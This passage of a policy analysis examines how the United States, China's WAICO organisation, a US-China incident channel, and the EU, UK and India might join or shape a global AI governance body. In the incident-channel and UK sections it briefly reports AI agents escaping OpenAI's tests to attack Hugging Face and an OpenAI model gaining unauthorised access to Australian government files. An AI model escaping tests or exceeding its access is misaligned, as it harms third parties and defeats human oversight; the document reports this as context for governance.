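### The Senate and Congress

A US president who wanted to join a global body by treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 voted, the treaty would need 67 votes, so 34 senators could block it.

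The United States can join an international body without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. It joined the International Labour Organization in 1934 and the World Health Organization in 1948 through joint resolutions, which need only simple majorities in both houses. A president can also make some commitments alone. These routes would be enough for a scientific panel or a forum, but a body with power to limit American companies would probably face demands for a treaty.

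Other members would also wonder how long the United States would stay. In January 2026 Trump ordered it to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. A treaty would be only slightly more secure, since Trump left a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019 without asking the Senate. If China thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the next president would pull out, it could be at most 70 per cent sure of American restraint after that election. Even without allowing for secret cheating, that is below the roughly 75 per cent it would need in the assurance game.

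Some members of Congress from both parties want limits on AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wrote in November that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a government programme that tests for risks including loss of control.

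These proposals concern American law, however. A senator who wants the Department of Energy to test American models may still refuse to let foreign inspectors examine them. A politician who proposed an American pause would also soon have to answer voters who fear that China would carry on. An international agreement is the obvious answer, so domestic support for limits could eventually become support for a treaty, but it is still far short of the 67 Senate votes needed for ratification.

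### The organisation China founded

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its action plan. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the organisation, WAICO, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, 38 countries had signed. India and the G7 and EU countries have not.

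The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved ratification on 6 November, making China the first, according to a foreign ministry spokesman quoted by Yicai, a Chinese business news service. Later that month, Russia's prime minister signed a decree accepting the agreement, Vesti reported. Klerk.ru, a Russian site for accountants, said the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but the Russian decree took effect that same day, so it is unclear whether a third state has ratified. Members nonetheless met in Beijing in November for what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* called WAICO's first summit.

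#### What the founding agreement provides

Magliveras, a professor of international law in Greece, went through the agreement article by article (2026). Its four stated purposes are to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, to expand cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment", to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and to address AI's risks together. WAICO's two organs are a Council of all members, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out.

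| Matter | Rule | Effect on a rival that joined |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Civilian AI only | Its military systems would stay outside |
| Admission | Open to all states, with the Council's approval | Existing members would decide whether to let it in |
| Decisions | Consensus if possible, otherwise two thirds of members present and voting | It would have one vote and no veto |
| Quorum | Two thirds of all members | Decisions could pass in its absence |
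| Funding | Dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, plus approved gifts and income from projects | A generous donor could pay for much of the work |
| Withdrawal | At least a year's notice | It could leave fairly easily |

With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and as few as 18 of them could take a decision. If all the G7 countries joined as well, they would have 7 of the 45 votes but need 16 to block a decision. An American official reading these rules would correctly conclude that the United States could lose every vote.

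China also has only one vote, so it too could be outvoted. It took less voting power than the United States did in 1944, when it helped found the International Monetary Fund with votes weighted by members' financial contributions. The United States still has about 16.5 per cent of the fund's votes, enough to block major decisions, which need 85 per cent. China's influence in WAICO will have to come from other sources. It proposed the organisation, hosts the headquarters and has by far the largest AI industry of any member. It may also provide much of the money. The agreement allows gifts from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves them and they don't distort the organisation's aims, but a secretariat that depends on a donor will usually consider the donor's wishes without being asked.

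Magliveras lists WAICO's functions as matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, helping members build their skills, coordinating their strategies and technical standards, encouraging open-source software, promoting global governance and working with other organisations. None of these would allow it to inspect anyone. The Council may set up subsidiary bodies, so it could in theory create one to test models, but that body would have no power to enter a laboratory or demand a model's weights. Of the five kinds of global body, WAICO is closest to a forum, though it also does some of a standard-setter's work and has a development programme.

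Safety is a small part of that programme. WAICO's three priorities are building capacity, matching supply with demand and supporting the UN's role, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. None is specifically about keeping AI under human control. WAICO doesn't impose limits on frontier models, so China's leadership of it is little evidence of whether China would accept limits on its own models.

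The Beijing summit previewed the agenda an American delegate would face. Mohammad Reza Ghaebi, of Iran's foreign ministry, called for affordable and non-discriminatory access to computing power and AI models, and warned against technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures". Although military AI is outside WAICO's scope, he also accused the United States and Israel of using AI in a war in which 168 pupils died at an Iranian school.

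#### Xi's calls for human control and China's plans

Xi has gone further than Trump in acknowledging the danger of AI. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times called the summit the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

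China's domestic plans, however, focus on growth. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with core AI industries worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that they were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. If the two figures cover the same industries, China reached the 1 trillion yuan target five years early. In August 2025 the State Council added a plan to spread AI through the whole economy, aiming for more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2030. Neither plan limits how capable a model may become.

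This is less contradictory than it seems. Most of these targets concern factories, hospitals and phones, and a country can pursue them without racing to superintelligence. The Chinese government also controls its own companies fairly closely. Since 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public. When Xi speaks of human control, he may partly mean the control that the Chinese state already has.

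A global inspectorate would need to see how Chinese companies train their models, as well as the models they haven't released. Chatham House thought China could not allow this. The companies publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and test those, but they don't publish the training process. Xi's words are compatible with a body that lets each government certify its own companies, but an American government would be unlikely to trust the certificates.

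### Public good or instrument of influence

China presents WAICO as a service to the world. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described it as an answer to developing countries that want to close the digital divide. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (reprinted by Xinhua, 2025), which China released with its proposal in 2025, calls AI itself "an international public good that benefits mankind".

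This view has some support from outside China. António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. Many of WAICO's members have few AI specialists and little computing power. They had no say in the chip controls and were not invited to Pax Silica, but WAICO is open to every state and gives each one a vote.

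Economists use "public good" more narrowly, for something that everyone can enjoy at once and nobody can withhold from others. Protection from an escaped superintelligence would fit that definition, but a training place in Shanghai would not, because only one person can take it and the host decides who gets it. Most of what WAICO plans to offer is like the training place. Such benefits give countries a reason to join, but they also give the country that supplies them leverage over the others.

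The Business Times argued that WAICO could shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. WAICO will match countries that need AI with suppliers, many of them presumably Chinese. Engineers trained on Chinese systems will find it easier to keep using them. If members then align their technical standards, Chinese products will comply from the start, while others may have to adapt. SESEC compared WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and left open whether the result would be real pluralism or Chinese standards in practice.

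WAICO could also influence the UN. Magliveras suggested that it might produce binding principles without another treaty, and that the UN would then struggle to exclude WAICO from its own discussions. The 38 signatories have about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly. They won't always vote together, but a text that 38 countries have already agreed on is a strong starting draft because most delegations have none of their own.

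Both readings can be true. A health ministry in Zambia that gets a useful diagnostic system has gained something, regardless of who made it or how it affects Beijing's standing. The Trump administration's programme for exporting American AI to friendly countries has a similar mix of motives. WAICO's record is too short to show which motive will dominate. Better evidence will come when the Council chooses between a Chinese supplier and a cheaper foreign one, or when a majority wants something that China opposes.

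Some WAICO members clearly don't think they have chosen a side. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the Call for Control. That makes sense, because WAICO offers them technology and training, and the institution proposed in the Call might protect them from other countries' frontier models. But that institution would depend far more on the United States and China joining than on these three countries.

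### What Washington and Beijing have agreed together

In September, Guterres asked the United States and China to talk about AI as the Americans and Soviets had talked about shared existential risks during the Cold War. The two countries had already begun such talks. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials before the summit, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China confirmed the channel, and the two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

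According to the White House, the two sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". They did not say what would count as an incident, or what each would have to tell the other.

#### What an incident channel could do

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July attacked another American company. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Chinese investigators would have traced the attack to computers in the United States and might well have taken it for an American intelligence operation. A quick message from Washington could have prevented retaliation that neither government wanted.

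But Washington would first have had to know about OpenAI's involvement, and OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until four days after Hugging Face announced it. Unless companies must report such events to their government immediately, the American official who answers the call may know less than the caller.

Beijing would also have to believe the message, and a government that had ordered the attack would probably call it an accident too. Suppose Chinese officials start out 60 per cent sure that it was an accident. They think Washington would always say so if that were true, and would say so 80 per cent of the time if it had ordered the attack. The claim then raises their confidence only to 65 per cent. If Washington also sent detailed records of what the agents did, and a guilty government could fake such records convincingly only 10 per cent of the time, their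 confidence would rise to about 94 per cent. The value of the channel thus depends on what the two sides are willing to send through it, and such records would also show a rival what American agents can do.

#### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's account repeated the phrase about human control. Neither side said which systems the guardrails would cover, what they would forbid or how anyone would check compliance.

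Bessent later said, more specifically, that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA. By contrast, Xi and President Biden agreed in writing in November 2024 that people, not AI, would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but "involved" could mean very little, since even an officer who approves 100 targets an hour, with 36 seconds for each, is involved in every decision.

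Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that the two countries needed to define clearly which decisions people must make, because commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also thought nobody had yet worked out concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Direct talks between the two countries could achieve more on military AI than WAICO, whose founding agreement excludes the subject.

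It is unclear whether officials have met under the new dialogue. The White House had promised a meeting by November, but VOA's report on the Shenzhen talks mentions none, and a conversation between presidents does not replace a working meeting of officials who can define an incident. There is reason for caution, because American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round under Biden.

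#### Whether this is shared interest at work

The September agreement is some evidence that the shared-interest argument can persuade even governments that resist a global body. Two days before Xi arrived at the White House, Trump told the UN that warnings about AI were like warnings about climate change. By the end of the week, his government had agreed to a channel that makes sense only if AI incidents can endanger both countries.

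Other motives could explain it, however. Both leaders wanted a friendly summit, trade was at stake, and a hotline is easy to announce. The hotline is also only a matter of coordination, since neither country has to give up a chip, a model or any part of its lead, and neither gains by ignoring a call about an accident. The two have made no concrete commitment to restraint in the AI race, where a state may gain by breaking its word.

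The agreement's bilateral form gives each side equal control of the agenda. No majority can outvote either side, and no third country can raise chip controls or Chinese secrecy. The United States and China both seem able to accept this, while each stays out of the bodies that the other leads. Advocates of a global body might therefore get further with a text that Washington and Beijing drafted together than with a better one from Helsinki or Oslo.

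Evidence that shared interest could support more than this would have to involve some sacrifice. For example, the two governments could agree to notify each other whenever an AI agent escapes from a test, even if no one abroad notices, which would mean admitting a weakness to a rival for the sake of safety. A definition of "incident" that covered only attacks on each other's territory would be much weaker evidence.

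The channel would also exclude every other country. If an American AI agent broke into a hospital network in Mumbai or Manchester, the Indian or British government could not use the channel. Nothing the two powers have announced would oblige either of them to pass on a warning.

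## What the EU, the UK and India would gain or lose by joining

In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Australia hadn't built the model and had no say in how OpenAI tested it. The European Union, the United Kingdom and India are in much the same position. They face the danger without leading AI development, which changes the shared-interest argument.

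The EU, the UK and India would give up less through restraint than the United States or China, because they have little chance of building superintelligence first. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said at the Labour Party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said that it lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quoted a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Even if Narayan was right, restraint by Britain, the EU or India protects nobody while the United States and China keep trying to build superintelligence.

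The safety such a country gains by joining a global body depends on how much its membership influences Washington and Beijing. In the worked game, the chance of disaster is 15 per cent if both leaders race, and a disaster is worth −400, so each bystander loses 60 on average from the race. If a country loses 1 by joining, for dues and diplomats, its membership must add about 1.7 percentage points to the chance that both leaders hold back to be worthwhile. If joining also causes a quarrel with Washington and the total loss is 10, it must add about 17 points. A government that doubts its membership would influence the leaders may therefore stay out.

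Membership can bring other benefits, such as early warnings, test results and a say in the rules. The EU, the UK and India don't all want the same ones.

### The European Union

The European Commission has acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI more openly than most governments. Henna Virkkunen, its technology commissioner, told the Finnish broadcaster Yle in August that the EU considered it one of the most serious security risks, as Cakirtekin reported in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026). On 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen backed a slowdown in frontier AI development in her annual speech to the European Parliament. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), she promised to invite the leading laboratories to talks and to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing and verifying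 advanced models.

Five days later she signed the Call for Control. By signing, she gave the Commission's support to exploring a global institution, but she didn't commit the Union to joining one or speak for the 19 member states whose leaders had not signed.

#### A rulebook to export or defend

The Commission's main claim to influence is the AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Von der Leyen told the Parliament that the law gave Europe the standing to lead international work on the problem. Virkkunen similarly told Yle that international companies take EU rules into account, so Europe helps to set the standards for AI.

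The Commission also says the Act already covers rogue systems. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the rules "fully fit for purpose", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* If he is right, the EU has less need of a global body. Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act. They argue that the rules don't apply to research, testing or development, and OpenAI's agents escaped during testing. Regnier replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Even on his reading, the Commission can do little about a model that a company keeps inside its data centres in Texas until something goes wrong and the effects reach Europe.

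The Commission also cannot test a model that another government won't let it see. After American export control orders, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official admitted anonymously that this could happen again. Fining a company for obeying its own government would not give the Commission access to the model. If the United States joined a global body with a right to test models, the EU would gain access that its own law cannot provide.

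The EU could also lose by joining. World Trade Organization rules require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. If a global body adopted light standards that suited the US, American officials could cite them as evidence that the AI Act was an unjustified trade barrier. Lawyers would argue over whether these rules cover AI models, which companies often sell as a service. But the risk gives the EU a strong reason to help write the standards.

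The EU would bring some experience to a global AI body's work. The Commission has sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, including Chinese start-ups, as Foo reported in *La responsable européenne des technologies estime que l'Union est « bien armée »*. Few other regulators are asking both American and Chinese developers how they keep their models safe. However, the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for such models, has only about 125 staff, and Benifei thinks this is nowhere near enough.

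#### Competitiveness and divided member states

Von der Leyen's September speech was as much about using AI as about restraining it. She compared AI to the printing press, which a German invented and people across Western Europe then mastered, and argued that Europe could come out ahead by using AI in factories, hospitals and energy grids, even if others built the leading models. A cap on frontier AI would do little harm to this plan. But she also wanted Europe to have more computing power and AI capabilities of its own, particularly for national security, and a cap that took effect before Europe caught up would leave it permanently behind.

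Her audience was divided. Sceptics in the Parliament pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). EU governments have disagreed for years about how tightly to regulate Europe's few developers. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Of those three countries' leaders, only Germany's has signed the Call.

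Support for controls can also weaken when they threaten exports. The Dutch prime minister signed the Call, but a new measure to limit China's access to chips has met opposition in the Netherlands, where ASML is based, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

These divisions would matter if the EU tried to join a global body. The Council of the EU, where member states vote, normally approves international agreements by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. The eight states whose leaders signed the Call have about 38 per cent of the population. France, Italy and Poland could block an agreement with any fourth state. Leaders who didn't sign may still support a global body, and France has its own Paris Call, but the Commission would have a lot of persuading to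 do within the EU.

#### Who would be the member

The EU and its 27 member states might all have to join. Under the EU treaties, only the EU itself may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules, and the AI Act contains common rules for testing frontier models. In 2024, the EU signed an AI treaty in its own name, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. But national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act excludes military systems. An agreement that covered civilian and military AI would therefore probably need both the EU and its member states as parties.

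Ratification by all EU member states can take many years. The Belgian region of Wallonia held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada in 2016, and eight years later several member states had still not ratified it. The EU could shorten the wait by applying part of an agreement provisionally, as it did with that one, but one reluctant parliament could still delay the rest.

The body's membership and voting rules matter too. Only states can be members of the UN, where the EU is an observer. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization changed its constitution in 1991 so that the EU could join alongside its member states. On each question, either the EU casts all their votes or the states vote separately. The World Trade Organization has a similar rule. In an AI body with such a rule, the EU could have 27 votes and India one, although India has about three times as many people.

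EU member states could join the scientific panel and the forum individually, as they do at the UN. A standard-setter with an incident registry would suit the Commission best, because its work would resemble work under the AI Act. The Commission might also accept civilian inspections, since the Act already lets it evaluate models. It would be much harder to persuade France, which has nuclear weapons and a military AI programme, to accept inspections beyond civilian AI.

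### The United Kingdom

Britain is increasingly exposed to AI-assisted attacks. Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Most of the models that worry him come from companies Britain cannot easily regulate alone.

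In his first speech to the UN General Assembly, on 22 September, Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" that could lead an international effort to create a single set of global AI principles and standards. The Otago Daily Times reported that he cited Britain's close ties with the United States, its improving relationship with the EU and its decent relations with China and India. His office added that Britain expected full visibility of new frontier models, which is a demanding request to make of companies based in another country.

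The UK's AI Security Institute makes this ambition more credible. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100, while its American counterpart gets $10 million a year. Few governments could offer a global body as much experience of testing frontier models.

#### Access to American models

Britain had not signed the Call for Control, launched the day before Burnham's speech. Darren Jones, the former minister, suggested that this was partly because Britain has special access to American models through the institute, and the government would want to stay in step with Washington. But he saw no reason why Britain couldn't sign, and urged Burnham to do so and then broker an agreement with the United States on how to apply the Call, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. This is Jones's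 interpretation, not the government's own explanation, but it is consistent with Britain's decision in February 2025, when it and the United States both declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, which China, India and the EU endorsed.

The institute's access to new models was already at risk when Jones wrote. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute or anyone else outside the United States. In the week of Burnham's speech, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. An American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute had still been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

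On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would be able to test the latest models before their release. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, The Telegraph attributed the American reversal to his lobbying, while Narayan credited a summit that King Charles had hosted for ministers and technology executives. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

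The dispute undermines the simplest version of Jones's explanation, because Washington restricted Britain's access even though Britain had stayed off the Call. Signing might still have made things worse for Britain, since Narayan's lobbying could have been harder if his prime minister had just endorsed an institution that Trump was denouncing at the UN.

Britain's dependence on the United States goes well beyond testing. On the day of his UN speech, Burnham also announced a military AI partnership with the United States, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). Some people in Westminster worry that Washington could switch off technology that Britain relies on.

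This dependence gives Britain reasons both to join a global body and to avoid one. If members had a legal right to test frontier models, British access would no longer depend on White House goodwill. But if China were also a member, the US might share less with Britain for fear that British officials would pass on what they learned. It could do so without breaking a treaty, because the institute's agreements with developers are voluntary.

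#### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's main proposal is the Manchester Compact, which he hopes G20 leaders will agree at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office has published four "guardrails" for it, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and use for the public good. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami this month.

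Much of this overlaps with the Call for Control, but the proposal contains no standing institution, and Britain has not settled what the compact would require. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing a Politico report, says that few people know what form the compact will take, and that Burnham will probably avoid any major move in Miami and begin private talks instead. One senior figure familiar with the discussions described the approach as something like a "coalition of the willing".

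The G20 acts by consensus, so Trump could block any text he disliked. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, the Associated Press (2026) reported. A coalition of willing countries could adopt stricter rules without him, but those rules wouldn't bind the US, where most frontier models come from. Burnham may seek a mild text for the whole G20 and firmer commitments from the countries that want them.

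Britain would also have more authority abroad if it had its own law on frontier AI, because other governments may ask why they should accept treaty requirements that Britain hasn't yet imposed at home. Jones wants mandatory testing, and the government is considering whether to require companies to report serious AI incidents. But Narayan said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

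The most attractive body for Britain would be a standard-setter that drew on the AI Security Institute's methods, since it would give British experts influence without letting foreign inspectors into British laboratories. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, wants a treaty to pause superintelligence and an agency modelled on the IAEA, but the government has shown no sign of going that far.

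### India

India mostly adapts AI to the needs of its own people and does not compete at the frontier. On the day the Call was launched, sources in its IT ministry told the Press Trust of India that they saw no reason to pause, because "we are not at the frontier end of it". They shared the safety concerns and were tightening the rules on reporting incidents, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They were asked about slowing down, not about the Call, but their answer shows why Indian officials may see a campaign to control frontier models as a matter for other countries.

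India still has a large stake in how the models behave, because it will run much of its economy on AI that other countries built. But it has limited means of checking that AI. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark, or standard test (Ayush, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, 2026). India would gain more from a global body that trained Indian testers and shared its results than from one that only restrained American laboratories.

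India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has become more worried about the risks of AI. Officials said in December 2025 that India planned no separate AI law, but Vaishnaw has since announced a consultation on one, saying the risks had crossed a "threshold". He also said that rules for a borderless technology must be globally aligned, and that people must be able to stop systems that go out of control, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*. This is close to the shared-interest argument, though he said nothing about joining a new organisation. He also criticised what he called the European habit of swatting every innovation early, which suggests India is unlikely to adopt rules like the EU's AI Act.

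#### Rules written without India

Vaishnaw cited the nuclear industry as a model for global AI rules, saying that countries had sat down together and agreed on principles. But India has always called the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory and refused to sign it. The treaty recognises only countries that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. China qualified with a test in 1964, but India did not test until 1974. India would probably object for the same reason to an AI agreement that let today's leaders keep their most capable models and forbade everyone else to build them.

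India nearly came under such a rule for chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India and 17 EU members, but exempted Britain and other close allies. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Indian officials can reasonably suspect that a body set up to control dangerous AI might also ration computing power.

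India therefore wants a say from the start. After Xi's visit to Washington, Sudeep Shrivastava, who helps to run the government's IndiaAI Mission, said it was very important for India and other countries to take part in the consultations that produce safety rules, rather than leave them to the United States and China. Vaishnaw expects India to take part as one of the world's top three or four AI ecosystems. That claim is in some tension with the IT ministry's insistence that India is too far from the frontier to need restraint. In negotiations, other countries would probably ask India to choose between having the influence of a leading AI country and receiving the exemptions given to countries that are further behind.

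#### Why India stayed out of WAICO

WAICO promises much of what India asks for, including training, access to technology and a voice for developing countries. Joining would also have given India a place in discussions that other members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, are using to shape AI rules. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) warned that staying out could isolate India just as it prepared to host the BRICS summit.

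But China leads the organisation, and Pakistan was a founding member. India has an unsettled border with China and fought a brief conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, in which Pakistan used Chinese-made fighter jets. If WAICO set up an incident registry, India's reports would reach both rivals. As a latecomer, India would need the Council's approval to join. China and Pakistan couldn't vote down its application by themselves, but the Council seeks consensus first, so they could make the process slow and humiliating.

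India also belongs to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, and the Tamil daily Dinamalar gave this membership as a reason for staying out. The coalition helps India obtain chips and minerals without putting it under a Chinese-led organisation, but it gives India no say over how American companies test their models. India's long-standing policy of strategic autonomy, or avoiding dependence on any one power, is hard to maintain in AI when the main suppliers, the US and China, are rivals.

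#### The New Delhi Declaration and the UN

India has tried to lead a process of its own. It hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which produced the New Delhi Declaration. The declaration's first endorsers included 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). All five powers endorsed it. The EU did so alongside member states including Germany, France, Italy and Spain (ThePrint, 2026).

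The declaration has seven themes, starting with wider access to AI resources, but no concrete commitments. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) notes its emphasis on national sovereignty. The United States endorsed it in the same week as Kratsios's speech against global governance, so Washington will evidently sign an international text on AI that imposes no obligations on it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that many people had hoped the summit would give countries other than the two leaders a credible way to shape AI, and that some of them left with mixed feelings.

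India prefers the UN for talks on governance. Kirti Vardhan Singh, its junior foreign minister, told the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July that the UN was the world's foremost platform for building consensus. He also said that developing countries had to close "glaring capacity gaps" before they could participate meaningfully, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). The dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

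These statements suggest that India could accept a UN-based forum or standard-setter that also provided training and computing power. It would be much warier of an inspectorate, and it would probably reject a cap on development unless the cap left it room to catch up.

### Brokering a deal or forming a bloc

People often call the EU, the UK and India middle powers, meaning states with real influence but no prospect of dominating. The label fits the UK better than the EU or India, which are larger, but all three lack a leading AI industry. One of Politico's sources said a successful Manchester Compact would be a huge victory for the middle powers. They could pursue it by brokering a deal between the US and China or by forming a bloc that those two countries could not ignore.

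#### As brokers

A broker is most useful when two sides cannot talk directly or do not trust each other's drafts. Trump and Xi already talk directly, so they don't need Burnham to carry messages. Neutral tests might be more useful to them. If British experts wrote a test for loss of control over AI that both governments thought fair, each could apply it to its own companies, and neither would have to accept a test drafted by the other.

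But China may doubt that Britain is neutral. Britain belongs to Pax Silica, works with the United States on military AI and depends on it for access to models. India also belongs to Pax Silica, and its disputes with China would make it hard for India to mediate. The EU is more independent as a regulator, but its investigations of American technology companies have angered the US government. Norway or Singapore might more easily win the trust of both the US and China, though neither has Britain's testing staff or the EU's market.

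Burnham's model, according to Politico, is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 when it agreed to strengthen financial regulation after the crash of 2008. By then the banks had already failed, and every government could see the damage. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Yvette Cooper, Britain's foreign secretary, wrote in July that the world must not wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima, as reported in The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). If Wilkinson and colleagues are right, a broker may be most useful now by preparing a text that governments could adopt quickly after a serious incident.

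#### As a bloc

A bloc has leverage only if it can withhold something that the leaders want. The EU, Britain and India do have a few such things, but each is hard to use:

| Source of leverage | Why the leaders might care | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's and India's markets | AI companies want the customers | Europeans and Indians want the models |
| ASML's chip-making machines | Makers of the most advanced chips need them | The machines contain American parts, and chipmakers already own many |
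| The AI Security Institute's expertise | It could lend credibility to a company's or a government's safety claims | It needs access that Washington can withdraw |
| Britain's G20 presidency | It lets Britain set the agenda for a year | Any member can block the outcome |

These assets would be more useful if the countries acted together, but each would be tempted to leave the effort to the others. Suppose 20 countries could each raise the chance that both leaders hold back by one percentage point, and each had to give up 1 unit of benefit to do so. A country acting alone would gain 0.6 units in safety and lose 0.4 overall. If all 20 joined, each would gain 12 in safety, or 11 overall. But a country that stayed out while the other 19 joined would gain 11.4 and give up nothing. A country with as much to lose in Washington as Britain might have to give up 10 units to join. It would then gain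 only 2 overall if it joined the other 19, and 11.4 if it stayed out.

An agreement that took effect only once all 20 countries had joined would remove this temptation, since a country that stayed out would get nothing. But each country could then hold out for special terms, and the United States would need to persuade only one to refuse. The dispute over British access shows how it might do so. The United States grants access country by country, so it can reward one member of a bloc and punish another.

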